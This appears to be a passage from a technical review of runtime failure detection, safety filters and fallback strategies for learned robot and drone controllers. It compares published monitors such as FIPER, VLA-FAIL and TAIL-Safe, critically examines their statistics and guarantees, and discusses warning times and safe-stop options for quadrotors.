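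FAIL-Detect's alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished, while those of an older method, STAC, usually came later. STAC samples 256 plans at every step and measures how much they change from one step to the next. Each check took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect. During one check, a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel more than 7 m with STAC and 20 cm with FAIL-Detect.

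Distribution shift also caused false alarms on the real robot. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, thresholds set from normal runs often flagged most of the successful runs. New thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but this requires collecting those runs first.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two signals in a monitor called FIPER. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar, according to random network distillation, *and* the sampled commands have high entropy. Both scores are sums over a short window of recent steps. The table gives averages over five tasks, two of them on real robots:

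| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Both scores are high | Set for whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | One constant value | 93% | 57% | 20% |

FIPER's main results use the thresholds in the first row, which the false-alarm proof does not cover. With the second-row thresholds, which it does cover, 16 percent of successful runs raised an alarm, compared with nominal rates of 1 to 10 percent. The test runs included changed objects and starting positions, to which the guarantee does not apply, and the real tasks had only ten calibration runs each.

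When failures are rare, most alarms are false. If a controller fails in one run out of 100, the rates in the first row produce about 38 false alarms for every real one, and those in the second row about 22. An operator who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

The alarm times in the table also don't show how much warning there was. An alarm at 30 percent of the time limit comes too late if the robot dropped the object at 20 percent. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over a whole run detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. *FailureSpot* (2026) more usefully compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

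### Learning unsafe states from human flags

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, guarantee a limit on missed failures rather than on false alarms. A person watches runs of the controller and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The monitor then raises an alarm when the robot comes close enough to the final state of any stopped run.

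The method sets the threshold for "close enough" by measuring the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the other error states, then taking the k-th smallest of these distances. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20 percent, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21. A refined version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

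In one test, a simulated quadrotor flew under model predictive control without information about where the obstacles were, and it hit them in 52 percent of flights. The alarm was permitted to miss 20 percent of these collisions, so no more than about 10 percent of all flights should end in a collision without an alarm. When the simulation ended each flight at the first alarm, 2 of 50 new flights (4 percent) ended in a collision.

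A real drone cannot end its flight instantly, and the guarantee does not promise any warning time. An alarm counts as a success even if it first sounds when the drone is already in the unsafe state. If the person stops runs only at the moment of impact, the monitor may not raise its alarm until impact either, so the person has to flag trouble early. In a second test, the researchers watched 200 simulated flights by a cloned controller that flies by camera, and flagged 45 once they were convinced the drone would miss a gate. The monitor's average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit.

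### Monitors for large vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Sampling many plans from such a network can be too slow for real-time use, so several monitors published in 2026 instead use numbers the network already computes.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals: the Mahalanobis distance of the features just before the network's output, and the disagreement between successive plans where the end of one overlaps the beginning of the next. Either signal alone can trigger the alarm, whereas FIPER requires both. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the combined rate is at most 5 percent when both are required, but can reach 10 percent when either is enough.

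Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two policies, and neither signal was best on every task. The plan-disagreement signal also reacts slowly, because the monitor smooths it heavily to ignore brief changes of plan. After a sudden jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven updates to move halfway to its new level.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared older monitors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, one of the policies in Cowling's study. They first trained the monitors on all six tasks, then on three tasks at a time and tested them on the other three. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs:

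| Monitor | Signal | All tasks in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's best score | Distance from successful runs | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, observation part | Distance from successful runs | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, command part | Entropy of sampled commands | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | Change between successive plans | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SAFE | Learned from 300 successes and 300 failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |

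Distance scores lost most of their usefulness on new tasks, because everything in a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the policy can do the task. Examples of failure helped even when they came from other tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor uses the network's internal features to estimate what fraction of the task remains, then subtracts the fraction that should remain after the elapsed time. If successful runs take ten seconds on average and an arm has not moved after three, the whole task remains instead of 70 percent of it, so the score is 0.3. The monitor needs no failed runs for training, and its AUROC on six real tasks was 0.78. It suits failures like that of Cowling's motionless arm, but it would miss a drone flying towards a tree if the drone was not behind schedule.

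### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects unsafe commands before they reach the motors. In the earlier wall example, a drone 1.5 m from the wall may approach it at no more than 1 m/s. If the learned controller commands 0.7 m/s, the filter passes the command on unchanged, but it reduces a command of 1.8 m/s to 1 m/s. The safety proof then depends on the barrier function and the vehicle model, and the learned network can be any size because the filter checks only its output.

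In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) built an early filter with such a proof, for a simplified car model and a single fixed, round obstacle. Their algorithm first verifies that a safe steering angle exists everywhere in the certified region. It then builds a small network that leaves safe angles unchanged and moves unsafe ones into the safe range.

Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in the CARLA driving simulator on three controllers that had learned by trial and error. Each controller ran 200 times with the filter and 200 times without it. Without it, they hit an obstacle in 8.5, 44 and 99.5 percent of runs. With it, two had no collisions and the third had one. Ferlez and colleagues attribute that collision to differences between the car model in the proof and the simulated car.

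Training with the filter seems to have produced a controller that was much less safe on its own. Its collision rate was 44 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the controller trained on the same obstacles without the filter. The controller trained with the filter also hit the kerb more often, in 30 percent of runs at the end of training compared with 8 percent, because the filter steers away from the obstacle without taking the edge of the road into account.

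### Keeping the robot near its data

Corrections can also take a robot into states that its data barely cover. Feldman and colleagues saw this when they turned their learned unsafe region into a constraint that the simulated quadrotor always had to obey. The quadrotor still collided in 36 percent of flights. The constraint concentrated its flights along the edge of the region, where collisions are more likely.

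Another version worked much better, reducing collisions to 6 percent. The original controller flew the drone until its planned path entered the unsafe region, and a backup controller then steered towards the nearest recorded safe flight. In 30 real flights, a drone with this backup avoided some of the behaviour that the researchers had flagged, such as flying through a ladder.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) introduced the models in its title, which a filter can use to keep a robot near its training data for a whole run. A density model estimates P(s, a), how common the pair of state s and command a is in the data. Rejecting every command with a low density looks only one step ahead. Kang (2022) explains in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* that the filter must also exclude states from which the robot cannot avoid leaving the data later, just as a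 barrier excludes states from which a crash is unavoidable.

The model therefore computes a function G that also takes the future into account. It starts with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeatedly applies the update

G(s, a) ← max( −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) ),

where f(s, a) is the next state and a′ is the command given there. Suppose a state and command have a density of 0.3, but every command available at the next state has a density of 0.02 or less. A density filter with a cutoff of 0.1 would allow the command. After one update, G corresponds to a density of at most 0.02, so the new filter rejects it. When the updates no longer change anything, G gives the highest density that the robot can stay above for the rest of the run.

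In practice a network has to learn G from the same data, so G can be wrong far from the data. Kang reports that the guarantee weakens as the learning errors grow, though the learned version still did better than a plain density filter in several simulated tasks. The cutoff also needs tuning. A simulated hopping robot fell over when the cutoff was too low and stood still when it was too high.

Staying close to the training data is safe only if the data show safe behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues' 11,500 recorded crashes include many flights straight at a wall, and a density model fitted to them would treat such a flight as normal.

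### Recovery on a robot arm

The execution guarantee of Ahmed and colleagues, described at the beginning, also relies on staying near the data. They reconstruct the scene from demonstration images, render what the arm's camera would see from many positions, and score each view. The score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how close the goal is to the centre of the image, and the second measures how familiar the view is. The second is exp(−D²/2), where D is the view's Mahalanobis distance from the demonstration images.

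Near the edge of the region with good scores, the recovery controller changes the command only as much as needed to keep the arm inside. The inequality in the published formula is reversed, because at the edge it would rule out any command that raises the score. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.

The researchers also tested the real arm with unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances during the run and new objects on the table. Recovery raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 45 to 83 percent, and a variant's from 42 to 84 percent. The method assumes that nothing new blocks the camera's view of the goal, and it doesn't check whether the gripper can grasp the object.

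*TAIL-Safe* adds a score for how well the gripper is placed to grasp the object. It also learns from failures, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real scene. They built the twin from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They then moved and turned the objects, added noise to the controller, and recorded about 500 runs for each task, about 40 percent of which failed.

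A small network combines the scores for visibility, familiarity and grasp into a single number h for each step. Another network learns to predict the worst value still to come in the run. Its training labels follow

y(t) = min( h(t), 0.99 y(t+1) ),

starting from +1 at the end of a successful run and −1 at the end of a failed one. A failure therefore makes every earlier label in that run negative, including the first. The network may partly learn which starting arrangements lead to failure, rather than when a run goes wrong.

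If the predicted value for a command is negative, the recovery procedure changes the command in small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, until the prediction is positive or ten steps have passed. This works only if that direction is informative. Ahmed and Begum also trained a network simply to classify states as safe or unsafe. It detected unsafe states almost as well as *TAIL-Safe*, with an AUROC of 0.987, but its output barely varied among them, and only 6.9 percent of its corrections succeeded. They judged success by *TAIL-Safe*'s own prediction, which favours *TAIL-Safe*.

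On a real Franka arm, the unassisted controller succeeded in 25 percent of runs at picking up a piece of candy and in 20 percent at moving an object to a bowl. With *TAIL-Safe*, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. Twenty-five percent of 50 runs is not a whole number, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. Fifty runs without a failure support a claim that the success rate is at least 94 percent for each task.

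The result holds only when objects are within 5 cm of their positions in the demonstrations and turned by no more than 30 degrees, and the light does not hide them completely. Beyond these stated limits the predictions become unreliable, and the monitor may not detect this. The twin also slightly overestimates success, having predicted it for 8 percent of the grasps that failed on the real arm. In the abstract of their paper, published at a robotics conference in July 2026, Ahmed and Begum describe a set of states from which the controller is "guaranteed to succeed". The evidence supports only the wording in the full text, that the controller "empirically succeeds" there.

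### Too little time to react

The *TAIL-Safe* paper gives two different figures for its warning time. The main text reports an average of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, and the appendix reports 23 milliseconds, which is less than one step.

For a quadrotor, the alarm's usefulness would depend on this difference in warning time. With the braking distance of v²/10 from the wall example, a drone warned 0.41 seconds before impact can stop in time only from speeds up to 4.1 m/s, and the limit falls to 0.23 m/s with 23 milliseconds of warning.

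Both limits assume that braking starts immediately. If the camera, the computation and the tilt needed for braking take 0.2 seconds in total, the limit with 0.41 seconds of warning falls to 2.1 m/s. A monitor that uses the internal features of a large network is also delayed by the time the network takes to compute them. AeroAct's network took about 0.8 seconds in real flight, so a warning of 0.41 seconds would come too late at any speed.

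### No safe stop in the air

A robot arm on a table can often just stop, but a quadrotor has to keep producing lift. Feldman and colleagues suggest hovering as one response to an alarm. This works if the drone can still estimate its motion. But if the alarm was raised because the camera was blinded, and that camera also supplies the position estimate, the drone can only try to stay level using its inertial sensor. If its tilt estimate is off by one degree, it accelerates sideways at about 0.17 m/s² and, ignoring air resistance, drifts 8.6 m in ten seconds.

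Hovering also uses up the battery, so the drone eventually has to land. Landing straight down requires clear ground, which a drone over a road or a crowd does not have. If the motors are cut at a height of 2 m, the drone falls for 0.64 seconds and hits the ground at about 6 m/s. This may be the best choice inside a netted test area, but it may be the worst above people.

A separate position sensor or a downward-facing distance sensor would make these fallbacks more reliable, as long as it does not fail together with the camera. Flight planning can also help, for example by keeping the drone within reach of a clear landing place and slow enough to stop within its warning time.

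### An untested fallback

A fallback can make a good controller less safe. Suppose the controller fails in a share p of runs, the monitor catches a share d of those failures in time, a share a of the other runs raise false alarms, and the fallback itself fails in a share q of the runs in which it takes over. The overall failure rate is then

p(1 − d) + q[pd + (1 − p)a].

In this example, the monitor catches 90 percent of flights that would fail (d), raises false alarms on 5 percent of flights that would succeed (a), and hands over to a fallback that fails 20 percent of the time (q). The monitor and fallback reduce a poor controller's failure rate (p) from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. They raise a good controller's failure rate from 0.5 percent to 1.1 percent, because most takeovers interrupt flights that would have gone well.

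The value of q therefore matters as much as the monitor's accuracy, but studies of monitors usually don't test what happens after the alarm. Testing the fallback from a calm hover would underestimate q, because in use the fallback may take over when the drone is already tilted, moving fast and close to an obstacle. Testers should record the drone's state at each alarm and start the fallback from those states, with the same sensor faults. By the zero-failure rule, showing that q is at most 5 percent requires 59 such takeovers without a failure.
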